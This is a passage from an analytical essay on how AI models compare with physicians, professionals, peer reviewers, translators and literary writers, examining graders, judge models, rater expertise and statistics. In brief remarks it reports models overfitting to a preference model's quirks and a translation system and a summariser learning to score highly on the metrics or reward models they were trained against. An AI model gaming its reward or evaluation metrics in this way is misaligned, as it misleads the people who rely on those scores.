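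Bai and colleagues are also cautious about the result because many of the writers' prompts struck them as "softball questions", and they thought they could easily come up with harder ones on which people would do better. They also found mistakes that most readers would miss, so raters may not have marked replies down for them. For example, when a prompt asked about the origin of the word "gaol", the model's account contained subtle errors that you would need a reference book to catch.

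### Physicians

Doctors should know their subject better than hired writers do. In May 2025, OpenAI released HealthBench, a set of 5,000 realistic health conversations, each ending with a message that needs a reply. According to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025), physicians wrote criteria for each conversation, such as facts that a good reply should include, and GPT-4.1 decides whether a reply meets each one. The score is the points the reply earns as a share of the maximum possible. Some criteria subtract points, according to *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025).

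OpenAI had physicians write replies both alone and by improving on models' replies. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that physicians working alone scored lowest. Physicians who started from the replies of September 2024 models improved them. By April 2025, GPT-4.1 and o3 were outscoring physicians working alone, and physicians who started from the newer models' replies no longer improved the scores.

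The second kind of comparison is more informative because a doctor who starts with the model's reply only needs to fix what is wrong or missing. Even o3, the best model at the time, earned only 60 percent of the points, so there was plenty left to fix. Physicians wrote the criteria, so it is odd that other physicians couldn't add some of the missing content. Perhaps they didn't notice what was missing or had little reason to spend time on a reply that already looked good. They may also have disagreed with the criteria about what the patient needed to hear.

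The scoring does seem to favour thorough replies. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of the AI summaries that Google shows above its search results, used HealthBench criteria to grade them. Of the 41,180 criteria in *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), 70 percent described content to include and 30 percent content to avoid. The typical summary had 12 criteria. Suppose that eight of the 12 are things to include and four are things to avoid, each worth one point. A doctor who gives the most important advice in two sentences might include three of the eight and nothing unwanted, which scores 38 percent. A long reply that includes seven of the eight and one unwanted thing scores 75 percent. The long reply may well be better, but a worried patient might be more likely to act on the short one. (HealthBench gives some criteria more points than others, so one crucial piece of advice can count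 for more than it does here.)

Doctors don't normally write such replies, either. They usually ask a patient questions and then give advice in person, and the patient can ask about anything the doctor left out. Developers train chatbots specifically to write complete replies to a single message.

The grader's reliability is also uncertain. OpenAI found that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with each other. But the physicians' grades in HealthBench's published data for checking graders cover only 34 criteria that many conversations share. In the study of Google's summaries, 85 percent of the criteria were written for a particular conversation, so most of a score can depend on kinds of judgment this check didn't cover. GPT-4.1 also graded its own replies. Deciding whether a reply mentions a particular symptom leaves less room for bias toward its own replies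 than picking the better of two, but some criteria require more judgment.

HealthBench Professional, released in April 2026, tests tasks that clinicians bring to a chatbot and gives the human side better conditions. The physicians had unlimited time and internet access. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* gives these scores:

| Source of the replies | Score |
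|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Physicians | 43.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.1 |

ChatGPT for Clinicians beat the physicians by 15 points, but 11 of those points came from how OpenAI set up the product, since the same model scored 48.1 without that setup. The other companies' models ranged from slightly better than the physicians to clearly worse. OpenAI also built the test and ran its own models on it, according to *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* (Becker's Physician Leadership). The company uses both versions of HealthBench to measure its progress, according to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT*, so its developers can see which changes raise the score, while the physicians had no such practice with the test.

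About a third of the conversations came from physicians who were deliberately looking for the models' weaknesses, and OpenAI overrepresented the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5. This selection should make the test harder for the models, so it doesn't explain their lead. On typical requests made in good faith, ChatGPT for Clinicians scored 69.0 and the physicians 55.7. But the difference was small enough to be chance on difficult requests made in good faith, which are the ones clinicians are most likely to want expert help with.

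### Professionals in 44 occupations

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers a much wider range of work, and experts choose the better work instead of grading it against a checklist. The tasks come from professionals in 44 occupations, who have an average of 14 years' experience. Each task consists of a request based on the professional's real work, any files needed, and the professional's own finished product, such as a report, spreadsheet or slide deck. A task takes a professional seven hours on average. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared the professional's work with the models' without being told which was which, and usually spent over an hour on each comparison.

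This is a much fairer test of human skill than a comparison with replies written quickly for a few dollars. The professionals were well paid, used their normal methods and had far more time than the models. They may also have had an advantage because they wrote the requests and knew exactly what they meant. But each model was compared with only one professional per task, who wasn't necessarily among the best in the field.

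Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the seven models in the 2025 study. Experts judged its work to be as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6 percent of comparisons and preferred the professional's work in the rest, so the model lost more often than it won.

Later models have done much better. Techzine's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4* reports scores of 70.9 percent for GPT-5.2 and 83 percent for GPT-5.4, from March 2026. These figures also combine wins and ties. If a fifth of the comparisons were ties, for instance, GPT-5.4 would have won 63 percent and lost 17 percent. It would have won more than it lost unless ties made up at least 66 percent of comparisons, which is hard to believe. OpenAI ran this test on its own models too.

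Expert graders agreed with each other only 71 percent of the time in the original study. That makes individual verdicts unreliable, but it can't explain a lead this large, because random disagreement brings the two sides' results closer together. A shared preference for something other than substance could create a lead, and the 2025 results contain a hint of one. Claude Opus 4.1, which was particularly strong on formatting and slide layout, came first, ahead of GPT-5, which was particularly strong on accuracy, such as following instructions and getting calculations right. When Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to check its work carefully, including how its pages looked, its win rate rose by 5 percentage points. Better presentation is useful, but it doesn't show that a model knows more about law or engineering.

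The experts may also have recognised some of the models' work. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. This could have biased the results for or against the models, depending on what the experts thought of AI.

GDPval leaves out a large part of what professionals do. Each request contains all the necessary context, and the model gets one attempt without asking questions. No task depends on specialised company software, much unwritten knowledge or talking to colleagues. In a follow-up experiment, models did worse when the request contained less context. A model may therefore produce a better report than an experienced professional once somebody has worked out what the report should cover and collected the files.

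Newer tests try to include more of this work. In November 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis released GDPx, which covers eleven fields and places models in simulated workplaces. One task involves searching about 2,000 files for the facts needed in a private equity deal. The best model completed only 12 percent of the work, and nearly all the models scored zero in finance and law, according to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*. Without human scores on the same tasks, we can't tell whether professionals would do better within the eight-hour limit.

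Results from other successors to GDPval also provide little evidence of how models compare with people. OpenAI now uses an internal version with longer assignments, GDPval v2. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than the previous model, but this compares only the two models. An independent version, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard*, uses blind comparisons to give models Elo ratings, the kind used in chess. Claude Opus 4.8 led it in June 2026 with 1890, but that rating is mainly a measure of how it ranks among other models. As models improve, developers have less use for comparisons with people, so the best evidence from such comparisons often concerns older models.

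### Paid reviewers of academic papers

Researchers who review papers for journals usually do it unpaid and in their spare time, so outperforming them might not show much. Gary King and Steven Worthington of Harvard used better-motivated reviewers from rapidPeer, a service they run that gives academics feedback on drafts before they submit them to a journal. Experts in the field choose the reviewers, who are paid well and told that good work may lead to more. When King and Worthington surveyed authors, 65 out of 74 rated the quality of their review as high or very high.

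King and Worthington took 134 of these reviews, covering 124 papers, and had Claude Opus 4.8 review each paper too. EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5, acting as judge, chose Claude's review in 132 pairs. In the other two, its choice changed when the order of the reviews was reversed. Three former journal editors also judged ten randomly selected pairs each, without knowing which review was Claude's, and chose Claude's in 26 of 30 judgments. King told Times Higher Education that he had expected to find good reasons to keep human reviewers and that his service would now have to change. The study has not yet been peer reviewed.

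The result is more credible because it was inconvenient for King and Worthington's own service. But the human evidence is limited. If you treat the 30 judgments as independent, the editors' true rate of preferring Claude could plausibly be from 69 to 96 percent. The real uncertainty is larger because there were only three editors, so one editor's taste affects a third of the data. Still, even 69 percent would be a clear lead over reviewers who were paid to do well.

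A bigger problem is that the editors hadn't read the papers. They could tell whether a review was clear, specific and constructive, but not whether its criticisms were right or whether it had missed the paper's main flaw. To such judges, a long review that raises many plausible points will look impressive, and so will one that covers every category on their list. Claude's reviews had higher average ratings in all seven areas the study assessed, including methods, theory, framing, sources and figures. An expert who sees that a paper's central assumption is false might reasonably write about nothing else, and would then score badly in most of those areas.

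King and Worthington also checked the reviews for errors, using a version of Claude without web access or other tools. They found that 57 of its 1,039 assessments of the papers were wrong (5.5 percent), compared with 152 of the human reviewers' 956 (15.9 percent). This is better evidence than the editors' votes, because an assessment counted as wrong only when the paper contradicted it. It also suggests that Claude wasn't winning just by saying more, since it made about eight assessments per review and the human reviewers made about seven. But assessments that nobody could verify counted as correct, so a reviewer who made vague criticisms would appear more accurate than one who made precise ones.

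Claude may also have had access to the published versions of some of the papers. The drafts date from 2019 onwards, and the published versions of older ones might be in Claude's training data or easy to find in a web search. Comparing a draft with its published version would reveal many of the changes earlier reviewers asked for. Repeating the experiment without web access, on drafts written after the model was trained, would show how much this affected the results.

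### When the judge is a model

GPT-5.5 and Claude come from different companies, so King and Worthington's judge wasn't grading its own writing, but it may still have favoured text similar to its own. Bai and colleagues saw an early form of this problem in 2022, when their preference model usually scored their own models' replies above those of hired writers, although crowdworkers only slightly preferred the models' replies. The researchers suspected that training had fitted the models too closely to quirks in the preference model's scoring.

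Model judges can also favour whichever answer comes first, or the longer one. Researchers typically instruct the judge to ignore the order and length of the answers, as in the prompt reproduced in *Writing-RL* (2025). The judge may not comply, so researchers also run each comparison twice, with the order reversed the second time, and keep only the verdicts that stay the same. Two of the 134 pairs were left undecided because their verdicts changed. The check works well for order but not for length, because a judge that always picked the longer review would give the same verdict both times.

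GPT-5.5 seems to have favoured Claude's reviews more strongly than the editors did. It chose Claude's review in all 132 decided pairs, but at the editors' rate it would have chosen Claude's in about 114. Even if the editors' true rate were 96 percent, a judge with that rate would choose Claude's all 132 times less than 1 percent of the time. The editors may have been less consistent than the model, or the model may have responded to features of AI writing that the editors cared less about.

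Agreement with people is a common defence of a model judge, but it is a weak test when one side nearly always wins. A judge that chose the AI review every time, without reading either one, would have agreed with the editors 87 percent of the time. GPT-5.5's decided verdicts can't be told apart from that judge's, so they add little to the editors' 30 judgments unless you already trust GPT-5.5 to choose the human review when it is better. Including some pairs with a deliberately bad AI review, one that invents criticisms or fails to mention an obvious flaw, could test this.

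For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues trained a model to predict the experts' choices. It agreed with experts 66 percent of the time, 5 percentage points less often than experts agreed with each other. They don't consider it a full substitute for experts. A model can consistently favour one side's work even when the gap in average agreement is small.

Experts can avoid many of these problems by reading the papers and rating each criticism separately. In one such project, 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. They judged whether each criticism was correct, important and supported by enough evidence. On a combined measure, a reviewing system built on GPT-5.2 scored 60.0 percent, while the top-rated human reviewer of each paper scored 48.2 percent. This comparison favours the humans because the best reviewer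 of each paper was chosen after the ratings were made, as with the best-of-three score for crowdworkers. A review also couldn't gain much by being longer. The result is therefore stronger evidence that a model can review better than specialists than any number of verdicts from GPT-5.5, though journal reviewers generally have less incentive to be thorough than rapidPeer's reviewers do.

Rating a reviewer's criticisms doesn't show what the reviewer missed. *Just Ask the Model* (Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5 Pro's reviews with paid expert reviews from The Unjournal, a platform that evaluates working papers in economics and social science. The model missed some of the experts' criticisms and raised generic ones, and its ratings of the papers clustered more tightly than the experts' did. The estimate of how many of the experts' points GPT-5 Pro covered also depends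 on another model's judgment. Because the experts' reviews were the standard, the comparison was much better at finding what the model missed than what the experts missed.

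## How the rater's skill changes the verdict: translation and literary prose

People who rate translations without knowing the original language can tell whether a translation reads well but not whether it is accurate. They are in the same position as the editors who compared Claude's reviews with human ones without having read the papers. Researchers have argued since 2018 about whether machines translate as well as people, and several have had different raters judge the same translations, so we can see how much the choice of rater matters.

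### The claim of human parity

In 2018, Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft announced that their system translated Chinese news into English as well as people did. Bilingual crowdworkers scored the system's translations and human ones, one sentence at a time. The researchers found no statistically significant difference between the two sets of scores, which they defined as human parity.

Läubli, Sennrich and Volk challenged the claim within months. They gave the system's translations and human ones to professional translators, who read some as single sentences and others as whole articles. With whole articles, the professionals preferred the human translations, and more strongly than with single sentences. Some mistakes can be missed when each sentence is read alone, such as calling a company by one name in the first paragraph and by another in the third.

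The choice of texts had also helped the machine. Toral and colleagues pointed out that about half of the Chinese test material had been translated from English, and translated text tends to be simpler than original text. The main translation contests now use only texts originally written in the source language.

Defining parity as "no significant difference" was also a problem, because raters who can't see a difference will produce that result. Suppose one rater in ten can tell which of two translations is better and the rest guess at random. The better translation then wins 55 percent of comparisons, and you would need nearly 800 comparisons to have an 80 percent chance of showing that this isn't luck. If half of the raters could tell, the better translation would win 75 percent of the time, and about 30 comparisons would be enough.

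It's worse if the other raters share a preference for something other than accuracy. If nine raters in ten can't judge accuracy but like smooth sentences, and so choose the less accurate translation 60 percent of the time, the more accurate one wins only 46 percent of comparisons. Collecting more comparisons would then make the wrong verdict look more certain.

### The same translations, different raters

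Similar claims followed in 2019 at the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which runs a yearly contest between translation systems. *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020) examines them for three translation directions. For German to English, the contest's raters had scored each translation against a human reference. Raters who do this may favour a translation that happens to be worded like the reference. Because the reference was the standard, the machines were compared with a second human translation instead.

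In the paper's new evaluation, raters compared all the translations with the original text. The paper rejects every claim except one, that a system had equalled (though not surpassed) human translators from English to German. So a more careful evaluation doesn't always overturn a claim of parity.

*Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), by Freitag and colleagues, gives the most direct evidence about raters. It covers ten sets of translations from the 2020 contest for each of two language pairs. Crowdworkers had already scored the Chinese-to-English translations, and a mix of researchers and translators had scored the English-to-German ones. Freitag and colleagues then had professional translators, who could see whole documents, mark the errors under the detailed MQM rules.

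The contest's scores correlated poorly with the professionals'. The professionals clearly preferred the human translations, and their ranking of the systems differed a lot from the crowdworkers'. Some automatic metrics matched the professionals' ratings better than the crowdworkers' ratings did.

One of the human entries was an unusually free translation. Linguists had taken an existing reference translation and reworded it as much as they could, with synonyms and different sentence structures. The professionals put a larger gap between this version and the machine translations than the contest's raters had. A likely reason is that a free translation is harder to check, because raters can't match its words to the original one by one, as they can with a literal translation, and must decide whether two quite different sentences mean the same thing.

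The two evaluations differed in method as well as in raters. One asked raters to mark every error, which forces people to read more closely than giving an overall score does, so some of the change may come from the instructions. As Almaghout and colleagues note, evaluators of translations also differ in motivation and leniency, so professional raters are not a uniform group.

### Human translators in recent contests

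Systems have improved a great deal since then. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) compared machine translations with human translations from professional agencies in 15 language pairs. For most pairs, raters used Error Span Annotation, with scores from 0 to 100. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best system overall, was level with or above the human translation in 10 pairs. The ratings couldn't clearly separate the translations in the top group, and the human translation was in that group for only six pairs.

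A year earlier, *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) reported human translations in the top group for seven of 11 language pairs. The drop in 2025 is hard to interpret because the organisers chose harder texts that year and added several languages. But English to Czech was in both contests, and its human translation fell from the top group to the third.

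The human translations did much better with some kinds of raters than with others:

| Raters in 2025 | Language pairs with a human translation | Human translation in the top group |
|---|---|---|
| Professional translators or linguists | English to Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Estonian and Icelandic; Japanese to Chinese | 5 of 6 |
| University linguists, annotators, researchers and students | Czech to German and Ukrainian; English to Czech | 0 of 3 |
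| High-performing workers on the crowdsourcing platform Toloka | English to Ukrainian, Russian, Serbian, Egyptian Arabic, Bhojpuri and Maasai | 1 of 6 |

If the six top placings had been spread at random over the 15 pairs, five or more would have landed in the first row only about 1 percent of the time. But each group of raters judged different languages, and different agencies supplied the translations, so the raters may not be the cause. Machines may be weaker at Icelandic, where the human translation beat Gemini by 10 points, though weakness in the language is a less convincing explanation for Japanese. Still, professional raters placed the human translation from English to Chinese behind ten machines.

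Egyptian Arabic was the only language pair in which crowdworkers ranked the human translation first. Many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead, the mistake that model annotators failed to penalise. Any speaker of Egyptian Arabic can spot this mistake, so these raters didn't need special skill to prefer the human translation.

Some of the verdicts against the human translators rest on weak evidence. Only one person rated the translations from Czech to German, and only one rated those from English to Czech. The two raters for English to Ukrainian went through about 200 words of the original a minute, which is roughly the speed at which people read for pleasure, though they also had to read the translation and mark its errors. (Kocmi and colleagues found, however, that speed didn't predict how well raters agreed.) In Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania, Gemini scored 9.8 out of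 100 and the human translation 9.6. The raters considered both translations nearly worthless and barely agreed with each other.

A translation researcher with experience of human translation also checked the contest's official ratings for Serbian and found obvious mistakes. Raters had failed to mark words that don't exist in Serbian and had marked correct passages as wrong. They had also penalised some translations heavily for using the Latin alphabet instead of Cyrillic, and scores for this fault ranged from 10 to 90.

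The researcher then re-rated nine of the translations on 40 documents. The human translation, which had been sixth in the official results, now scored about the same as those of the second and third best systems, but still clearly worse than Gemini's.

The researcher also marked exceptionally idiomatic passages, which departed from the original's wording but kept its meaning and sounded completely natural. These made up about 4.2 percent of the human translation, 3.5 percent of Gemini's and around 1 percent or less of most other systems'. GemTrans, a middling system that made many grammatical mistakes, had the highest share, at 5.7 percent. Counting only errors leaves such passages out of the score. When the researcher credited them and subtracted the errors, the human translation finished third, behind Gemini and a system called Shy-hunyuan-MT.

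This was one person's judgment of a small sample. It suggests that poor-quality ratings had lowered the human translator's rank by several places but hadn't produced Gemini's lead.

### Good raters, weaker references

Professional raters don't always prefer human translations. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) collected the MQM ratings from three years of WMT contests. Human references scored best in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of three in 2024. That year the Japanese-to-Chinese reference came second of 15, the Spanish one eighth of 15, and two German ones sixth and ninth of 19.

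This standard is hard for human translators to meet, because one translation has to beat the best of many. If a human translation and 14 systems were all equally good, the human one would come first only one time in 15. Kim and colleagues also rank by average score, without testing whether the gaps are larger than chance would explain. In the 2024 contest's main ratings, which used a different method, both German references and the Spanish one were in the top group, though they could still have been several places from the top by score.

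The human references also contained many mistakes, with at least one marked error in 19 to 87 percent of their segments, depending on the language pair. The highest rate was in a Chinese-to-English reference from 2023 that came 12th of 16. In 2024, the organisers warned two agencies that an automatic check had found their translations poor. The agency for Russian improved its work, while the agency for Hindi insisted its translations were flawless. Raters later placed the Hindi reference in the third group.

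These translators are professionals but not necessarily the best, and they were working on an ordinary commercial job. Kocmi and colleagues point out that the references don't go through the same editing as a sworn translation or a published novel. The results therefore support the claim that the best systems often match or beat an agency's typical work, but they don't show how the systems compare with a leading literary translator who has months to work on a book.

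Replacing the human raters with automatic metrics wouldn't solve the problem. The metrics used in 2025 ranked Shy-hunyuan-MT first in all but one language pair, but human raters ranked it well below the best systems in several. Its developers had trained it against similar metrics, so it had probably learned to score highly on them, much as an over-optimised summariser learns to score highly on its reward model.

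Future contests may provide less evidence on the question. Many language pairs in this year's contest have no human reference (WMT, 2026). The references that do exist are machine translations that people have corrected or that the organisers have selected and checked automatically, according to WMT's plans for testing metrics. These references may be better than what an agency produces from scratch, but beating them would not show that a model translates better than a human translator.

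### Trained readers and everyone else

In the 2025 contest, fiction received the highest scores of any kind of text, even though people usually consider it the hardest to translate. Kocmi and colleagues suggest that raters who look for errors may give high marks to a translation that misses the author's voice. Judging voice takes readers who know what to look for. The fiction also hadn't been selected for difficulty, as the news and social media posts had, which may partly explain its high scores.

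Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, tested whether such readers reach a different verdict. They recruited 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes, nearly all of whom had finished or were taking a Master of Fine Arts (MFA). For each task, a writer produced a passage of up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 celebrated authors, such as Han Kang, Salman Rushdie or Margaret Atwood, following instructions on what it should contain. The models GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions, with examples of the author's work.

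Readers then saw a human excerpt and an AI excerpt side by side, without labels, and chose which was better written and which was closer to the author's style. The readers were the same 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated people from Prolific. Together they made 10,920 judgments.

The study reports its results as odds ratios, which can look more dramatic than they are. Each one divides the odds that readers choose the AI excerpt by the odds that they choose the human one. If readers choose the AI excerpt 58 percent of the time, these odds are 58/42 and 42/58, or 1.38 and 0.72, so the ratio is 1.9. An odds ratio of 0.13 therefore means that readers chose the AI excerpt about 27 percent of the time. The table gives each ratio with the share of choices it implies:

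| Readers | Question | AI with prompting alone | AI after fine-tuning on the author's books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | Better written | 0.13 (27%) | 1.87 (58%) |
| Trained writers | Closer to the style | 0.16 (29%) | 8.16 (74%) |
| General readers | Better written | 1.82 (57%) | 5.42 (70%) |
| General readers | Closer to the style | 1.06 (51%) | 16.65 (80%) |

When the chatbots were only prompted, the trained readers preferred the human excerpts by a wide margin, but the general readers thought the AI excerpts were better written. A researcher who recruited only from Prolific would have concluded that 2024 chatbots wrote better literary prose than MFA-trained writers.

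The trained readers also agreed with each other much more, with a kappa of 0.41 on quality and 0.58 on style, compared with 0.08 and 0.10 for the general readers. Such low agreement could mean that the general readers were guessing or that they had real but very different tastes. Guessing alone can't explain their choices on quality, because those choices would then have been close to 50 percent, and the preference for AI was far too consistent across hundreds of readers to be luck.

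On style, though, 51 percent is what you'd expect from people who were guessing. Few people have read enough Annie Ernaux to say whether a paragraph sounds like her. By the 2018 definition of parity, the models had matched the trained writers at imitating famous authors, but the trained readers saw a clear difference in the same kinds of pairs.

The trained readers may have recognised the AI excerpts and rejected them on principle instead of judging their quality, since writers have reasons to resent chatbots. The excerpts were recognisable, because Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, identified 97 percent of them. The more confident Pangram was that an excerpt came from a model, the less often trained readers chose it, while general readers' choices hardly varied with Pangram's confidence.

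Part of the trained readers' dislike seems to concern the writing itself. Measurable features of style, especially the number of clichés, accounted for about 16 percent of the link between a text being detectable as AI-written and being unpopular. The rest could come from faults that are harder to count or from prejudice, and hiding the labels can't separate the two if readers can guess which texts are AI-written.

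### After the model has read the author's books

Chakrabarty and colleagues then fine-tuned ChatGPT separately on the complete works of 30 of the authors. This is an extreme case of drawing on the right source, since the model no longer has to infer from a prompt whose writing to imitate. The trained readers now preferred the AI excerpts, by a little on quality and by a lot on style. The general readers preferred them by even more.

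With both groups of readers combined, the fine-tuned model won more than half of the comparisons on quality for 28 of the 30 authors, and on style for 29, so the result didn't depend on a few easy authors. How much an author had written made no clear difference. Fine-tuning and generating the text cost $81 for the typical author.

Pangram now flagged only 3 percent of the AI excerpts, and clichés no longer explained much of the trained readers' choices. This is consistent with fine-tuning having removed the habits that had put these readers off. It also means that trained readers who wanted to vote against AI could no longer tell which excerpt to vote against. The trained readers' agreement on quality rose from 0.41 to 0.67, so they largely agreed on which excerpt was better, and they preferred the AI excerpt more often.

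Skilled raters therefore don't always prefer the human writing, as the Serbian translations also showed. The trained readers had already shown that they could see a difference when the AI prose was weak, so their later preference for AI is much harder to dismiss than that of the general readers, who preferred AI from the start.

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports the reasons that readers gave. The experts preferred the human text in 82.7 percent of cases when the model was only prompted, and the AI text in 62 percent after fine-tuning. The 131 general readers preferred the AI text in both conditions. Both expert figures are further from 50 percent than those in the first study, which would happen if the follow-up counted the majority verdict of several experts on each pair. The 28 experts appear to be the same people as before, doing the same kind of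 task, so the follow-up is not an independent replication.

General readers mostly mentioned flow, organisation and clarity, and often said that a text was easier to follow. Experts wrote about narrative voice, characters' inner lives, imagery and syntax, and how these served the passage's meaning. The two groups were to some extent judging different qualities. Prose that is easy to follow may be worse at conveying a confused or evasive narrator, but a reader who values ease will still prefer it.

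Many of the 21 writers interviewed after the experiment said they could no longer confidently tell good AI writing from human writing. Some decided that the value of writing lies more in the process and intention behind it than in the quality of the text. That's a reasonable view of why people write, but it concedes that AI text may be as good as human text, and the experiment was testing the quality of the text.

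### Beating an imitator is different from beating the author

In this study, the model and the trained writers both imitated a famous author, and readers compared the two imitations with each other, not with the author's own prose. So the results don't show that AI writes better than Nobel laureates.

In the terms used for chess, the author is the fine-tuned model's demonstrator, and transcendence would require the model to score higher than the author. The experiment shows only that the model scores higher than trained writers imitating the same author. Suppose readers would give the author's own passages 90 points, the model's imitations 70 and the trained writers' imitations 65. The model would then beat the trained writers but score 20 points below the author.

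The model couldn't surpass the author on closeness to the author's style, because the author's own work is the standard and gets full marks by definition, just as an exact copy of a human answer key does. The model could in principle surpass the author on quality, and this would be fairly easy to test. In one of the tasks, writers and models had to produce a specific passage from Ottessa Moshfegh's novel *My Year of Rest and Relaxation*. Readers could compare the model's version with the original, though the researchers would have to exclude anyone who recognised the original.

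Imitation may also understate the human writers' skill. American writing programmes teach students to find their own voice, and a writer who has spent years on that may be less practised at imitating Rushdie's. The fine-tuned model had been trained on everything the author had published. The result might have been different if the writers had used their own styles. They also weren't yet comparable to the authors they imitated. They were between 25 and 35, and most were still students, although many had published in respected magazines and some had book contracts.

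Finally, 450 words is about a page and a half, which is enough to show voice and control of sentences, but not whether a writer can build a plot or develop a character over 300 pages. Chakrabarty and colleagues say the models of the time couldn't do this on their own.

### Better than the average person

The writers in that study were a select group. Other researchers have compared models with very large samples of the public, where the question is how far above average a model must be for the result to be impressive.

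*Divergent Creativity in Humans and Large Language Models*, a University of Montreal study by Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues, used data from 100,000 people who had taken a short creativity test. Participants tried to name ten words that were as different from each other as possible. A program then scored each list by how rarely its words appear in similar contexts, so "cat" and "treaty" score higher than "cat" and "dog". GPT-4 scored above the human average, but no model reached the average score of the more creative half of the participants.

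The second finding may sound as though the models were barely above average, but that isn't so. In a normal distribution, the average of the top half lies

√(2/π) ≈ 0.80

standard deviations above the overall average. About 79 percent of people score below that point. A model could therefore beat 72 percent of people, which is roughly what GPT-4 managed at its best setting, and still fall short of the average of the top half. Such a model would also beat 44 percent of the people in that half. The average of the top tenth is a much tougher standard, with about 96 percent of people below it. (Real scores don't follow a normal distribution exactly, so these figures are approximate.)

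This model's percentile is more informative than calling it "above average" or "below the top half's average". Both descriptions are true, but a writer could choose the first to make the model sound clever or the second to make it sound dim.

GPT-4 did best on this test at a high sampling temperature. The most common answers are the worst ones here, so a model gains by choosing less probable words. The chess models did better at a lower temperature because the most common move among their demonstrators was usually a decent one.

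The rater here is a formula, which can't distinguish original thinking from an odd list of words. Someone with a high score can avoid obvious associations but may not be able to write a story anyone would want to read.

### When popular preference is the right standard

Researchers can ask the public directly which stories they prefer. Time's *We Want to Love Human Storytelling, But AI Is Simply More Engaging* (2026) reports a study that found AI storytelling more engaging than human storytelling. If an experiment of this kind asked 1,700 readers for one verdict each, it would measure the public's preference to within about 2.4 percentage points. Adding more readers would make the measurement more precise, but it wouldn't make the readers better at noticing clichés. The result would be good evidence of what people enjoy, but it wouldn't reliably show what an experienced editor would publish.

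Whether that matters depends on what the text is for. If a thriller is meant to keep people reading, then its readers are the right judges, and an expert who finds the prose flat is judging something else. The same goes for product descriptions, birthday poems and most newsletters. A model that reliably produces stories readers enjoy more has surpassed the human writers by a standard that publishers care about a great deal.

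Popular preference is a bad standard when readers would change their minds if they knew more. Suppose a translated medicine leaflet says "twice a week" where the original says "twice a day". Patients may find the leaflet clearer and more natural than a correct translation and prefer it by a wide margin. Getting the dose right matters most to them, but they can't read the original, so their preference doesn't show which translation is correct.

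Literary prose is in between. Trained readers object to some things that general readers would also dislike once someone pointed them out, such as the tenth use of the same stock image. Their other objections are matters of taste, on which a creative writing degree gives no special authority. The study doesn't show how much of the disagreement was of each kind. One way to find out would be to show general readers many excerpts from the same model and see whether they still preferred it after having the chance to notice its habits.

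Researchers can also plant errors to test beforehand whether their raters can see a difference. Kim and colleagues built a set of deliberately damaged translations, some with the wrong names and others with a "not" added or removed. Native speakers who could see the original preferred the undamaged version 99.8 percent of the time and called the rest ties. Most of those errors were easy to spot, so a rater could pass this test and still miss the subtle ones that separate a good translator from a very good system. A study that claims parity between the two would need to plant errors that subtle.

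## How much of the lead comes from imitation and how much from later training

The chess networks and simulated experts showed that imitation alone can take a model past its demonstrators. But GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and the other recent models in the comparisons above also had several other kinds of training, and researchers tested only the finished models. When such a model writes a better report than a professional, its lead could come from what people wrote, what raters preferred, what other models wrote, or practice on problems with checkable answers. One reviewer of *GPTs are predictors not imitators* thought that by 2024 the extra training had left the question of what text prediction alone could achieve with little practical importance. The question still matters for understanding whether learning from people limits a model to their level.

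There may be no single correct way to divide the credit, because the stages depend on each other. Suppose a model scores 40 percent on a test after imitation and 80 percent after further training with rewards, but a network trained with the same rewards and no imitation scores zero. Imitation could be credited with half of the final score, because the rewards added the other 40 points, or with all of it, because the model would score nothing without imitation.

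### Rewards for checkable success

Some problems have answers that a program can check, such as a sum with a known result or code that must pass certain tests. In reinforcement learning on these problems, the model writes many attempts at each one, including its reasoning, and a program checks the final answers. Training then makes successful attempts more likely and failed ones less likely. Nobody has to demonstrate a solution or judge the reasoning, so the skill of writers and raters no longer sets an obvious limit on the model's skill.

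The model has to succeed occasionally, or there is nothing to reward. If it solves a problem in 5 percent of attempts, a batch of 64 attempts has a 96 percent chance of including at least one success. If it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, that chance falls to 0.6 percent. Imitation usually makes the first successes possible, and rewarding them teaches the model to succeed reliably.

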